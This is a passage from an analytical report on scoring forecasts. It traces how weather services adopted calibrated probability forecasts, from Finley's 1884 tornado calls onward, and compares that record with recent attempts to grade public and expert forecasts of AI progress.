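Moving between the first two rows only trades one kind of error for another. Critics who look at one failure at a time miss this, because each change does reduce the kind of error they are complaining about. Hindsight makes this worse, because people who know an attack happened tend to exaggerate how predictable it was.

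Agencies also learn to hedge. Tetlock and Mellers give an invented example, a forecast that China "might eventually fissure into regional fiefdoms", but only if its leaders manage badly and global growth stalls for a long time. They recommend that analysts state probabilities, which others can score, and let politicians decide how high a probability justifies action. They admit that politicians may not want this job, because few would publicly accept any chance of missing a radioactive bomb in an American city, and tolerating no misses means accepting any number of false alarms.

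### The public AI forecaster

None of these experiments involved public forecasters of AI, so what follows is inference. Tetlock warned Beck that the laboratory differs greatly from the outside world, where people are skilled at managing impressions and each side tries to influence the other.

Most public AI forecasters know what their audience thinks, whether they write for investors, sceptical readers or supporters who already fear a catastrophe. The 1989 experiment suggests that they will drift toward their audience's views, perhaps sincerely. Answering to opposing audiences might help. Tetlock thought that checks and balances should in principle lead to more complex thinking, although too many overseers can cause paralysis. A forecaster whose work both Gary Marcus and Daniel Kokotajlo will examine can't easily please both, and so has more reason to anticipate objections.

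Accountability to critics only works if the forecaster respects them. Tetlock said that political partisans always deny the other side's legitimacy to some degree. If AI forecasters do the same, a company leader who sees reporters as hostile, or a campaigner who sees sceptics as mouthpieces for industry, will probably respond to criticism by repeating their claims more firmly.

Public forecasters have also committed themselves before most criticism arrives. Amodei's insistence that his forecast about code had come true looks like the self-justification in the experiment, but we can't tell the cause from one case. Kokotajlo has published dates and then moved them in both directions, so committing publicly doesn't always make forecasters rigid. The students had taken sides on moral and political questions and received no new evidence, whereas forecasters get new evidence every month. A forecaster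 who gives a median as this quarter's estimate has probably also committed to less than one who says something will happen.

Slow feedback may be the biggest difference between AI forecasting and the tournament. Tournament forecasters who were judged on outcomes saw a new result about every ten days, and still took months to pull ahead of those judged on process. Someone whose main forecast is about 2030 has had no such feedback on it. The researchers said it was unclear whether their findings would hold where people had fewer chances to learn from feedback. Randomness and politics are also significant problems in AI forecasting. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a doctoral dissertation supervised by Tetlock, reports that accountability generally didn't improve judgments on highly random or politically charged tasks, and sometimes made them worse.

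Outsiders can judge the reasoning behind a forecast about a distant date long before they can judge the result. The physicist who collected $500 from the AI Futures Project, for example, found mistakes in the model behind *AI 2027* a year and a half before 2027 began. The tournament gives some reason to expect that forecasters will explain their reasoning more usefully when they know others will examine it. It also suggests caution about judging forecasters by their reasoning alone, because the process group wrote the most persuasive explanations of the three randomised groups but made the least accurate forecasts.

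AI forecasters may be vulnerable to ping-pong too. One who reacted to every complaint would move dates later after being called alarmist and earlier after failing to foresee a breakthrough. A sensible response to new evidence, such as Kokotajlo's move to an earlier median in April 2026, can look the same to outsiders. Only a series of scored forecasts could distinguish the two, because a forecaster who is learning should make fewer errors in both directions.

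## How weather forecasting came to publish probabilities

Meteorologists have a long record of scored forecasts, which AI forecasters lack. *Probability forecasting in meteorology*, a review by Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler, calls the field unique in having very large sets of probability forecasts that have been evaluated in detail. (Murphy was a meteorologist and had no part in the LEAP survey.) American forecasters took about eighty years to get from yes-or-no tornado forecasts to a nationwide percentage chance of rain. Both the science and the methods of judging forecasters improved in that time.

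### The tornado forecasts of 1884

In the spring of 1884 Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps, which then ran the national weather service, began an experiment. Usually twice a day, he stated whether conditions in each of 18 districts were favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes. He counted these as forecasts of "tornado" and "no tornado" and reported that more than 95% were correct. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pools the results:

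| | Tornado occurred | No tornado occurred | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right in 96.6% of his 2,803 forecasts, with 28 correct forecasts of a tornado and 2,680 correct forecasts of no tornado. Two months after Finley published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time.

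Finley was a much better forecaster than this comparison suggests. A tornado followed 28% of his warnings and less than 1% of his all-clears, so a tornado was about fifteen times as likely as usual when he issued a warning. Yet he could have raised his score to 98.2% by withdrawing all hundred warnings, because 72 of them were false alarms. To get the highest percentage of correct calls, a forecaster should warn only when a tornado is more likely than not, and tornadoes are so rare that this is almost never the case.

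Several people proposed better scores within months. Gilbert ignored the correct all-clears and subtracted the hits that luck would produce. Finley gave 100 warnings and tornadoes occurred on 51 of 2,803 occasions, so random warnings would have scored 100 × 51 / 2,803 = 1.8 hits. Finley forecast a tornado, or one occurred, or both, on 123 occasions, which gives:

(28 − 1.8) / (123 − 1.8) = 0.22

The philosopher C. S. Peirce treated Finley's forecasts as if an infallible forecaster had made some and a random one the rest, and calculated that the infallible share would have to be 0.52 to produce Finley's table. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle devised a measure that gave 0.14, and later wrote that the real mistake was averaging warnings and all-clears into one percentage. Meteorologists still use versions of these measures, often under the names of people who rediscovered them. The WWRP/WGNE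 Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research offers Finley's forecasts as a sample dataset.

All of these measures took Finley's forecasts as plain statements of yes or no. In 1890 another critic, Nichols, argued that a warning of tornadoes could be justified at a probability too low to justify an ordinary weather forecast, because the event matters more. This is the decision rule from the earlier example of the campaigner and the minister. Nichols also thought that forecasters should indicate how likely the event was. The Brier score, which came sixty years later, shows what Finley could have gained by doing so:

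| Forecast | Correct calls | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Finley's calls, read as 100% or 0% | 96.6% | 0.0339 |
| "No tornado" every time, read as 0% | 98.2% | 0.0182 |
| 1.8% every time, the average frequency | not applicable | 0.0179 |
| 28% with each warning, 0.9% otherwise | not applicable | 0.0153 |

Finley could only have known the percentages in the last row afterwards, but a few months of records would have given him a fair estimate for the next season. By using probabilities, he could have given all his warnings and still scored better than someone who never warned.

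According to AlabamaWX's *Ban on Word Tornado Lifted On This Date in 1952*, his superiors thought that the panic his forecasts caused did more harm than the storms. A ban on the word "tornado" followed in 1887, and official forecasters could not use it freely until 1952.

The affair also produced an early argument for what this report calls a resolution rule. H. H. Clayton, who studied forecasts made at Blue Hill Observatory near Boston, observed in 1889 that specific forecasts are more valuable but fail more often, so judges usually allow some latitude. He wanted that latitude stated exactly, to remove "personal judgment or bias", and wanted the public to know how the forecasters defined rain.

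### Degrees of confidence

William Ernest Cooke became Western Australia's first Government Astronomer in 1896 (Hutchison, 1980, *William Ernest Cooke, first government astronomer*), and his job included issuing weather forecasts. In 1906 he wrote that every forecaster feels confident on some days and doubtful on others, and that the public should know which. He rated his confidence in each forecast from five, for near certainty, to one, for the barest possibility. Historians long considered this the first explicit treatment of uncertainty in weather forecasts, but Murphy (1998), in *The early history of probability forecasts*, reports that earlier discussions have been found.

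Cooke's grades gave him some protection. If a forecast graded two failed, he had already told people not to rely on it. But the grades also left him open to criticism, because readers could count how often the forecasts he graded five came true.

In 1920 Cleve Hallenbeck, of the Weather Bureau office in Roswell, New Mexico, described forecasts for the Pecos Valley that gave the chance of rain as a percentage. Wilks thinks this may be the first account of recognisably modern probability forecasts, because Hallenbeck attached a number to a clearly defined event (*Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts*).

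Glenn Brier argued for probabilities before he published the score used throughout this report. Keith Lyons quotes a 1944 paper for the Weather Bureau in which Brier wrote that probabilities would make forecasts more valuable and easier to check. His 1950 score gave the Bureau a way to judge its forecasters without penalizing them for honestly saying 30%. The Bureau adopted probabilities nationally fifteen years later.

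### Practising in private

In the meantime, the public heard "rain", "no rain" or a word such as "chance". In *An Experiment in Probability Precipitation Forecasting*, a 1965 report from the Weather Bureau's Philadelphia office, Stallard writes that forecasters too often committed themselves to rain or no rain when they couldn't tell which, and he blames fear of criticism. Some forecasters meant 50% by "chance" and others less than 20%. By his account, weather forecasters tried to avoid blame by sounding certain, whereas the intelligence analysts Sherman Kent described had avoided it by being vague.

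From February 1963 to January 1965, the Philadelphia office tested whether its forecasters could do better by using numbers. Four times a day, the forecaster on duty wrote down the chance of measurable rain or snow at the airport in each coming period, usually twelve hours long. The table shows how often measurable rain or snow fell, at two lead times counted from the weather map on which the forecast was based.

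| Stated chance | How often it rained or snowed, 12 to 24 hours ahead | How often it rained or snowed, 36 to 48 hours ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19% | 21% |
| 30% | 33% | 34% |
| 40% | 37% | 33% |
| 50% | 52% | 31% |
| 60% | 61% | 52% |
| 70% | 69% | 70% |

The forecasters were very well calibrated for the following day. Further ahead, events given a 50% chance happened about as often as those given 30%, though some of these figures come from few cases (only ten forecasts of 70%, for example). Stallard concluded that beyond 36 hours the average forecaster could not reliably tell apart probabilities between 40% and 100%, and recommended using fewer, coarser numbers that far ahead.

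In June 1965 George Cressman, who headed the Bureau's National Meteorological Services, set out a nationwide plan in a memo, which is reprinted in Diemer (1966), *Final Report on Precipitation Probability Test Programs*. He wrote that the most practical way to tell people about uncertainty is "through the language of probability". He wanted to educate the public first and to train some of the forecasters briefly.

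Offices in the western United States then practised for six months without publishing anything. The Bureau defined the event as at least 0.01 inch of precipitation in the official rain gauge during the stated period. Forecasters could choose from thirteen probabilities, including 2% and 5% for dry places. They calculated their own squared errors on the data sheet, and a regional office returned the results every month. For the first 36 hours, the local offices' Brier scores were 21% better than those from always forecasting the average frequency for the place and season, which meteorologists call climatology. For the next 36 hours, they were 6% better. Wilks dates the official national programme to 1965, but the western offices did not publish their probabilities until April 1966.

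Practicing in private spared forecasters some of the pressures described in earlier sections. If a forecaster wrote down 80% for a day in November 1965 that stayed dry, the error appeared on a data sheet, but no newspaper mocked it and no farmer complained. By the time the public saw the percentages, the forecasters had already made many of their beginners' mistakes. A common one was overstating the higher probabilities. Instructions sent to offices at the end of 1965 warned that forecasts of 60%, 70% and 80% were usually too high.

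### The objections

Some forecasters and members of the public resisted probability forecasts. Edward Epstein, a meteorologist who did much of the early theory, wrote in 1966 that the evidence for using probabilities was so clear that forecasters would have adopted them much sooner if not for doubts about how to use and interpret them. He thought meteorologists had these doubts even more than the public did.

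One dispute was about what the number should describe. In 1968, Curtiss wanted "30%" to mean that rain was expected over 30% of the area. Epstein replied that people care about rain where they are, and that explaining expected coverage would only complicate matters.

Curtiss also doubted that anyone could use the numbers to make everyday decisions. Epstein had already proposed a test. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is one in three should be equally willing to take either side of a small bet at two to one. Users also needed to know whether they could take the numbers at face value, and Epstein showed how a record could answer that. A reader starts with some trust in the forecaster, expressed as a number *L*, and updates it as forecasts come due:

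realistic chance of rain = (*L* × stated chance + rainy days) / (*L* + days so far)

Epstein put his own *L* at about 10, which meant that a forecast of 50% could easily stand for anything between 20% and 80%. If a reader with the same initial trust sees a forecaster say 50% on a hundred days and it rains on only 30 of them, the reader should treat the next 50% forecast as (5 + 30) / 110, or about 32%. After that many results, the reader's initial trust hardly matters. According to Wilks, the national service was producing about 12,000 checked forecasts in half a year by 1980, and its forecasts have been so well calibrated over many years that users can take them at face value.

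This answered most of the objections, but the question of public understanding remained.

### Learning from one's own record

*Verification of Operational Probability of Precipitation Forecasts, April 1966-March 1967* (Dickey, 1967) covers the first year of public probability forecasts at 43 western stations. Every station beat climatology across its "today", "tonight" and "tomorrow" forecasts combined. For "tomorrow" alone, about a tenth of the stations did worse than climatology.

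Dickey had to deal with the problem that a raw Brier score favored offices in deserts, because dry places are easier to forecast than rainy ones. Two stations both scored 0.11, but one had done better than average for its climate and the other much worse. Comparing each station with climatology, or with other stations in similar climates, was fairer. A league table of AI forecasters would have the same problem, because someone who answers easy questions can look better than someone who answers hard ones.

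Dickey urged all forecasters to keep their own scores and draw their own calibration graphs. Studying this record, Dickey said, could show forecasters that events they give a 70% chance happen only 55% of the time, and they could then correct the error. But it would not teach them to tell wet days from dry ones, which takes better models and closer attention to each situation. Dickey noted that this second skill accounted for far more of the score than calibration did.

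*Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977), also by Murphy and Winkler, found that American forecasters could give reliable probabilities for rain and for maximum and minimum temperatures.

### Saying what one believes

Forecasters at a calibrated service can still report probabilities that differ from what they believe. *Probability Forecasts* (Murphy and Winkler, 1974) describes a 1972 survey of forecasters at the National Weather Service, as the Bureau was by then called, which received 689 replies, a response rate of 68%. About half the respondents said their forecasts were affected by how they thought the public would interpret the number. Some moved their forecasts toward a clear yes or no, and others toward the climatological average.

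These forecasters had been scored for years under a rule that rewards honesty but penalizes small departures from it only lightly. By the algebra given earlier, a forecaster who believes 70% and says 80% worsens the expected Brier score by only (0.8 − 0.7)², or 0.01, and a few angry phone calls could easily outweigh that.

Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguishes three ways for a forecast to be good. A forecast has *consistency* if it matches what the forecaster believes, *quality* if it matches what happens, and *value* if it helps somebody make a better decision. The 1972 survey found a failure of consistency. Outsiders can measure quality from the record, but they can't see what a forecaster believes, so they have to ask forecasters whether they shade their forecasts, as Murphy and Winkler did, or give them less reason to.

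Like the campaigner's inflated 20%, a rain forecast raised from 30% to 50% to protect picnickers misleads people who face a different decision, such as a builder deciding whether to pour concrete.

### The Weather Channel's extra rain

Forecasters who sell advertising have another audience to please. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) checked 169,163 forecasts that the American broadcaster published online for 42 places between November 2004 and January 2006. Same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated, but the channel greatly overstated low chances of rain. When it gave a 20% chance for the same day, which it did 4,930 times, rain fell only 5.5% of the time.

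The excess was larger in the warm half of the year. From April to September the average same-day forecast chance of rain was 26%, and it rained on 18% of those days. In the colder months the figures were 21% and 18%. The channel also seemed to avoid saying 50%. Eight days ahead it said 60% on 4,082 occasions and 50% on only 95, though nobody can know that much about the weather so far ahead. These forecasts were worse than climatology.

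Bickel and Kim blame the channel's software. Its meteorologists changed a description, for instance from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", rather than the probabilities themselves, and a program adjusted the numbers to fit. The program appears to have treated all probabilities below 30% as roughly equivalent, because all of them counted as a dry forecast. Computers produced the forecasts for seven or more days ahead with little human correction.

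A commercial motive would push in the same direction. If the channel forecasts a 5% chance of rain on each of a hundred summer days and it rains on five of them, viewers who get wet will feel misled. If it says 20%, it has at least mentioned rain, and on the other 95 days people enjoy the sunshine. A proper score also penalizes the exaggeration only slightly. Saying 20% when the true frequency is 5.5% adds about 0.02 to the expected Brier score.

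There is some direct evidence for this motive. In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), Nate Silver reports that Bruce Rose, the channel's meteorologist who explained its procedures to Bickel and Kim, later told him the channel would probably be in trouble if its rain forecasts had no bias. The remark doesn't prove that anyone designed the software to produce the bias, but it suggests why nobody hurried to remove it.

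Accuracy may also bring a broadcaster few viewers. *Verification of Public Weather Forecasts Available Via the Media* (Brooks, Witt and Eilts, 1997) compared about a year of Oklahoma City forecasts from the National Weather Service and the main local media. It found no clear answer as to who was best, so an ordinary viewer could hardly have told.

The Weather Channel did not archive its forecasts, so Bickel and Kim had to copy them from the website every day to measure the bias.

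### What "30%" means to the public

In an American rain forecast, "30%" is the chance that at least 0.01 inch will fall at a given place during the stated period. Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, asked pedestrians in five cities what the phrase meant. New York, where people had lived with such forecasts for decades, was the only city where a majority chose the meteorologists' meaning, that it rains on three out of ten days like tomorrow. In Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan, the most common answer was that it would rain 30% of the time, followed by the answer that it would rain over 30% of the area.

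Some of these mistakes matter more than others. Someone who expects rain over 30% of the city has about a 30% chance of getting wet, and will make the same decision about an umbrella as someone who understands the forecast. Someone who thinks it will rain for 30% of the day is sure it will rain, and may cancel a picnic for nothing. Gigerenzer and colleagues recommend that experts always say what the percentage is a percentage of. Wilks reports that confusion about rain probabilities persists among forecasters and people trained in statistics as well as the public.

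People can use a probability even if they cannot define it. The psychologist Susan Joslyn and her colleague Jared LeClerc ran experiments in which participants decided, night after night, whether to pay to salt a town's roads or risk a larger penalty if the roads froze. In a 2012 paper, they reported that participants who saw the probability of freezing made better decisions and trusted the forecast more than those who saw only a predicted temperature. In a 2015 paper, they reported that slightly reducing the number of false alarms had little effect on how often people followed the advice they received, but adding a probability improved both compliance and decisions.

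These were laboratory tasks with small sums at stake, and participants learned the outcome after every decision. Still, they suggest that Finley's superiors could have issued warnings that people would keep heeding despite 72 false alarms in a hundred, if each warning had included the probability. People given a 28% chance would have known in advance that most such warnings would be false alarms.

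### What made it work, and what AI lacks

Weather forecasters had four advantages that made calibrated public probabilities possible.

| Condition | Rain | AI progress | A one-off AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent feedback | Several results a day | Months for test scores, years for effects on jobs | Cannot exist |
| A defined event | 0.01 inch in the official gauge | Exists for tests and some survey questions, but not for most uses of "AGI" | Possible |
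| An archive | Forecasts and gauge readings on file | Exists for forecasting sites and expert panels, but is patchy for executives' remarks | Possible for the forecasts |
| A verifying institution | The weather service, with outside researchers checking | Partial: research groups score some forecasts, with no duty to score them all | Possible for earlier steps only |

AI forecasters could have most of what is missing from the third column if somebody paid for it. Archiving executives' dated predictions would take little more work than Bickel and Kim did with a spreadsheet. But the Weather Bureau employed the forecasters it scored, so it could order them to use thirteen fixed values and send in their sheets every week. Nobody can require this of a chief executive or a campaigner.

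Slow feedback is harder to fix. The Philadelphia forecasters were well calibrated for the next day and poorly calibrated for the day after that, so a good record on AI questions that resolve within a year is weak evidence that the same person's probabilities for 2040 are well calibrated. Bickel and Kim point out that calibration need not be worse for later dates, because a forecaster who knows less can move toward the average frequency. Twenty years of records supplied that average for rain in Philadelphia, but nobody has one for the arrival of human-level AI.

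Forecasters can get no feedback on a catastrophe that can happen only once, even if people define it precisely, archive every estimate and fund an independent judge. Tornadoes are rare too, but Finley recorded them on 51 occasions in three months, enough for his critics to work out how useful his warnings were.

Weather forecasters also never had to worry about self-negating warnings, because rain falls whatever they say.

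## How AI forecasts have been scored

Since 2022, a few research groups and writers have collected dated claims about AI and compared them with events, though nobody does this as systematically as the Weather Bureau checked its rain forecasts. Some found that nearly everyone underestimated AI, and others found that the most famous predictions about AI failed. Both findings can be correct because the scorers chose different claims by different people.

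### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament produced the extinction estimates quoted earlier. Over four months in 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered its questions. The organisers rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

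The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers when it was written. On four of those questions, about AI's test results, AI did much better than either group of forecasters expected.

| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
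| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in dozens of subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the Olympiad, the superforecasters' 2.3% earns a Brier score of 0.95, close to the worst possible. The experts' 8.6% earns 0.84.

The experts look better here, but they did worse on green technology, where both groups expected too much. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected 320,000 tonnes and the median expert 600,000. People who expect fast progress in their own field will look far-sighted if it happens to speed up.

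Across all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate, and both easily beat a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters did no better than two crude rules, which were to assume no change or to extend the current trend. Those rules did well because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. On the AI tests, the no-change rule would have been even less accurate than the superforecasters' forecasts.

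The institute had also hoped to learn whose views on extinction deserve more trust. It divided participants into four groups by short-term accuracy and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so the more accurate forecasters were about as worried as the rest. This is weak evidence because the participants differed little in accuracy and few of the questions were about AI.

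### Forecasts for 2025

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked 421 people to forecast where AI would be at the end of the year. Epoch AI, which analysed the results, describes most respondents as fairly junior in the field. Three-quarters of respondents gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

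| Question | Value at the time | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (1 is the human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contest tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
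| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

These forecasters predicted the test results well, apart from Cybench, but expected only about half the annualised revenue (what a company would earn in a year at its current rate) that the companies reached. Part of the error arose because the survey gave them a starting figure that was several months old. They also expected the public to become much more worried about technology than it did.

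Another set of questions asked whether OpenAI would raise the danger ratings it gives its own models. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a rise for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time, but three questions are far too few to judge anyone by. A fourth question, about persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025. OpenAI's own decisions settled these questions, and some respondents had lowered their forecasts because they thought it would be reluctant to report a rise.

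Respondents who expected human-level machines before 2030 were about as accurate overall as the others, so a year of results couldn't show which group was right about the longer term.

### Todd's review

Murphy and colleagues question their LEAP panel every month, and the Forecasting Research Institute also puts questions to superforecasters and the public. Most of the panel's headline forecasts are for 2030, when the median expert expects AI to use 7% of US electricity and be a daily companion to 15% of adults. Some forecasts could be checked sooner, and Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, compared several of these with results in October 2026.

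| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd 32%, most others lower | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | Todd 23%, well above average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Most about 3 hours, Todd 6 | AI reached 3 hours in April 2026 |
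| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated the speed of AI progress the most, that AI experts underestimated it less, and that company leaders slightly overestimated it. The superforecasters seem to have adjusted since the 2022 tournament. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, their median date for AI that can complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time is 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public.

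Todd openly admits forecasting mistakes. Of the informal projections in the March 2025 article on AGI, about three were on track and three or four were too slow. Of five formal forecasts, three outcomes fell within Todd's stated ranges, and the other two forecasts were much too slow. Todd also gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, but it did so in September 2026. The only forecast that may prove too high is $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026.

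Todd gives two main reasons for underestimating progress. Progress had sped up in 2024, and because it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, Todd often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also thought of test scores in percentage points when they were growing by doubling. A score that rises from 2% to 32% has doubled four times, and one more doubling takes it to 64%. At 32%, the test looks about a third finished in percentage points, but it is about 70% finished when counted in doublings from 2%. Scores can't keep doubling as they near 100%, but scores on FrontierMath got most of the way there within two years.

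AI Digest's respondents forecast a FrontierMath score of 40% for the end of 2025, which was almost exactly right. Months later, most LEAP panelists forecast a lower score for the end of 2026. AI Digest had recruited largely from people who follow AI closely and expect it to move fast, which helped on this question but probably also explains why its respondents overestimated public concern.

Academic researchers made the largest miss. In December 2024 AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, questioned 1,580 people who had published at the leading conferences for *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Todd, their median date for AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem like the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054, but AI solved one 21 months after the survey. One early solution can't prove that median unreasonable, but researchers' dates had been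 getting earlier for years. Sarma and colleagues note that the median for machines outperforming people at every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey. It was 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. Each survey had different respondents, but repeated revisions in one direction are the sign of slow adjustment described earlier.

### AI 2027, graded by its authors

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored a whole scenario that they had helped to write. They compared the speed of real progress with the speed in the scenario, so a score of 1 means that progress matched the scenario and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. For example, the scenario had an AI company reach a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI, which started from $300 billion, got there in October, after about six months, which is roughly a third of the predicted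 pace. But OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in the scenario.

They concluded in February 2026 that the quantitative measures had moved at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. A July note raised this estimate to about 75% as more data came in. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70–90%.

The February figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Grouping them into categories and averaging the categories gave between 58% and 66%, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four predictions about computing power are exactly on pace and one about valuations is at 0.3 of the predicted pace. The average of the five predictions is 0.86, but the average of the two categories is 0.65. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer the categories.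 That seems sensible when several predictions measure nearly the same thing, but it also lets a single odd prediction count for a lot.

The score also depended on whether progress was compared with the group's model or its graph. The length of coding tasks that AI could handle grew at 1.04 times the pace predicted by the group's April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace in the graph it shared at the time, which contained an error. Since the public saw the graph, 0.66 seems the fairer score for what the group told its readers, though 1.04 seems to better reflect the accuracy of what it believed.

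Lifland and Kokotajlo also judged most of the scenario's descriptions to be on pace, though they may have been generous. For example, the scenario predicted that coding agents would take instructions through workplace chat programs such as Slack. The two doubt that this became especially common but think the spirit of the prediction was right. An outside grader might have given it half credit.

One scenario predicted that events would happen sooner than they did, but it was still closer than most surveys, and Todd calls it one of the most accurate forecasts. It underestimated how much the largest AI company would earn, predicting $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. The grades don't measure calibration, because most of the scenario's events came without probabilities.

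### One hit in five

On its own, the AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives a very different impression. The website tracks the "loudest public predictions" about AI. By 4 September 2026 it had logged 11 predictions and settled five, only one of them as a hit. The four misses were Hinton's prediction about radiologists, Amodei's about code, Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

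The correct forecast was that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which the superforecasters had thought very unlikely. The site credits it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who had bet on it against the researcher Paul Christiano. But winning the bet only shows that Yudkowsky thought gold was more likely than Christiano did, and he could still have put the chance well below 50%.

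The site publishes its rule for scoring each claim and links to the evidence, which is more than most critics of AI forecasts do. But it scores Hinton on whether the number of radiologists fell, which tests his advice rather than his prediction.

### How the choice of claims decides the verdict

Whether AI forecasts look too early or too late can depend on which ones are scored. Suppose a hundred people forecast when AI will pass some test. The ten whom reporters quote say 2025, the other ninety say 2029 or later, and the median of all hundred is 2033. AI passes in 2027. Someone who scores only the quoted forecasts will find all ten too early and can report that AI is overhyped, while someone who scores the survey will find the median six years too late and can report that people underestimate AI.

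The choice of events has a similar effect. A scorer who selects tests will mostly find forecasts that were too slow, and one who selects changes to working life will find more that were too fast. Test scores and revenue rose faster than almost anyone expected, but Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on economic growth or employment by now. Whether Altman's claim about the workforce came true depended on employers as well as software.

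The date of scoring can also skew the results. A forecast that something will happen by 2025 is due at the end of that year, but a forecast that it won't happen before 2054 can be proved wrong at any time before then and can't be proved right until 2054. So a scorer in 2026 will find that some long-range sceptical forecasts have failed and none have succeeded, even if most eventually turn out to be right. Todd's review has the same problem because it came out ten weeks before many of the forecasts were due. The record score on a test had already passed one forecast of 32% and can't go down, so that forecast had failed, but the $225 billion forecast could not fail until the end of December.

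The AI Progress Tracker's *Machines of Loving Grace Tracker* (2026) rates 18 predictions from a 2024 essay by Amodei, including a 95% cut in cancer deaths and a doubling of the human lifespan. The average rating was 18 out of 100 at the end of November 2026. Amodei expected the medical advances to take five to ten years after powerful AI arrives, so a low average doesn't mean his predictions have failed. The ratings are also the site's own judgment of progress so far, so they can't show whether his dates were right.

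Scorers can prevent this by fixing the list of claims before anyone knows the outcomes and then scoring all of them. The 2022 tournament, LEAP and the AI Digest survey fixed their questions in advance, but the AI Forecast Ledger began in June 2026, after the deadlines for all five of its settled claims had passed.

### What no record has tested

Between 2022 and 2026, most forecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve at tasks with checkable answers. This is weaker evidence than it may seem that they also underestimated the danger.

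Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives figures that allow a rough calculation. The median superforecaster thought there was a 74.8% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2100 that AGI exists. The median for extinction from AI by then was 0.38%. If extinction requires AGI, the implied chance of extinction once AGI exists is:

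0.38% / 0.748 = 0.51%

So a superforecaster who became certain that AGI was about to arrive, but changed nothing else, would raise their estimate of the risk only to about 0.51%. The same calculation for the AI experts, who put the chance of AGI at 87% and the risk at 3%, gives about 3.4%, nearly seven times as high. Dividing one median by another is crude, and only five of these experts answered the question about AGI. Superforecasters might also raise the 0.51% if they decided that an early arrival left less time to make AI safe. But most of the gap between the two groups comes from what they think such an AI would do, and test scores can't resolve that disagreement.

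The closest thing to a test is the question about whether OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The rating rose, though the median forecaster had given that only a 30% chance. Epoch AI attributes the miss mainly to respondents who doubted that models could give real help to people without expertise, and mentions another study in which superforecasters and biologists made the same mistake. These misses are some reason to take warnings about capability more seriously. But the rating covers only what a model could help someone do, and nobody has scored forecasts of actual attacks.

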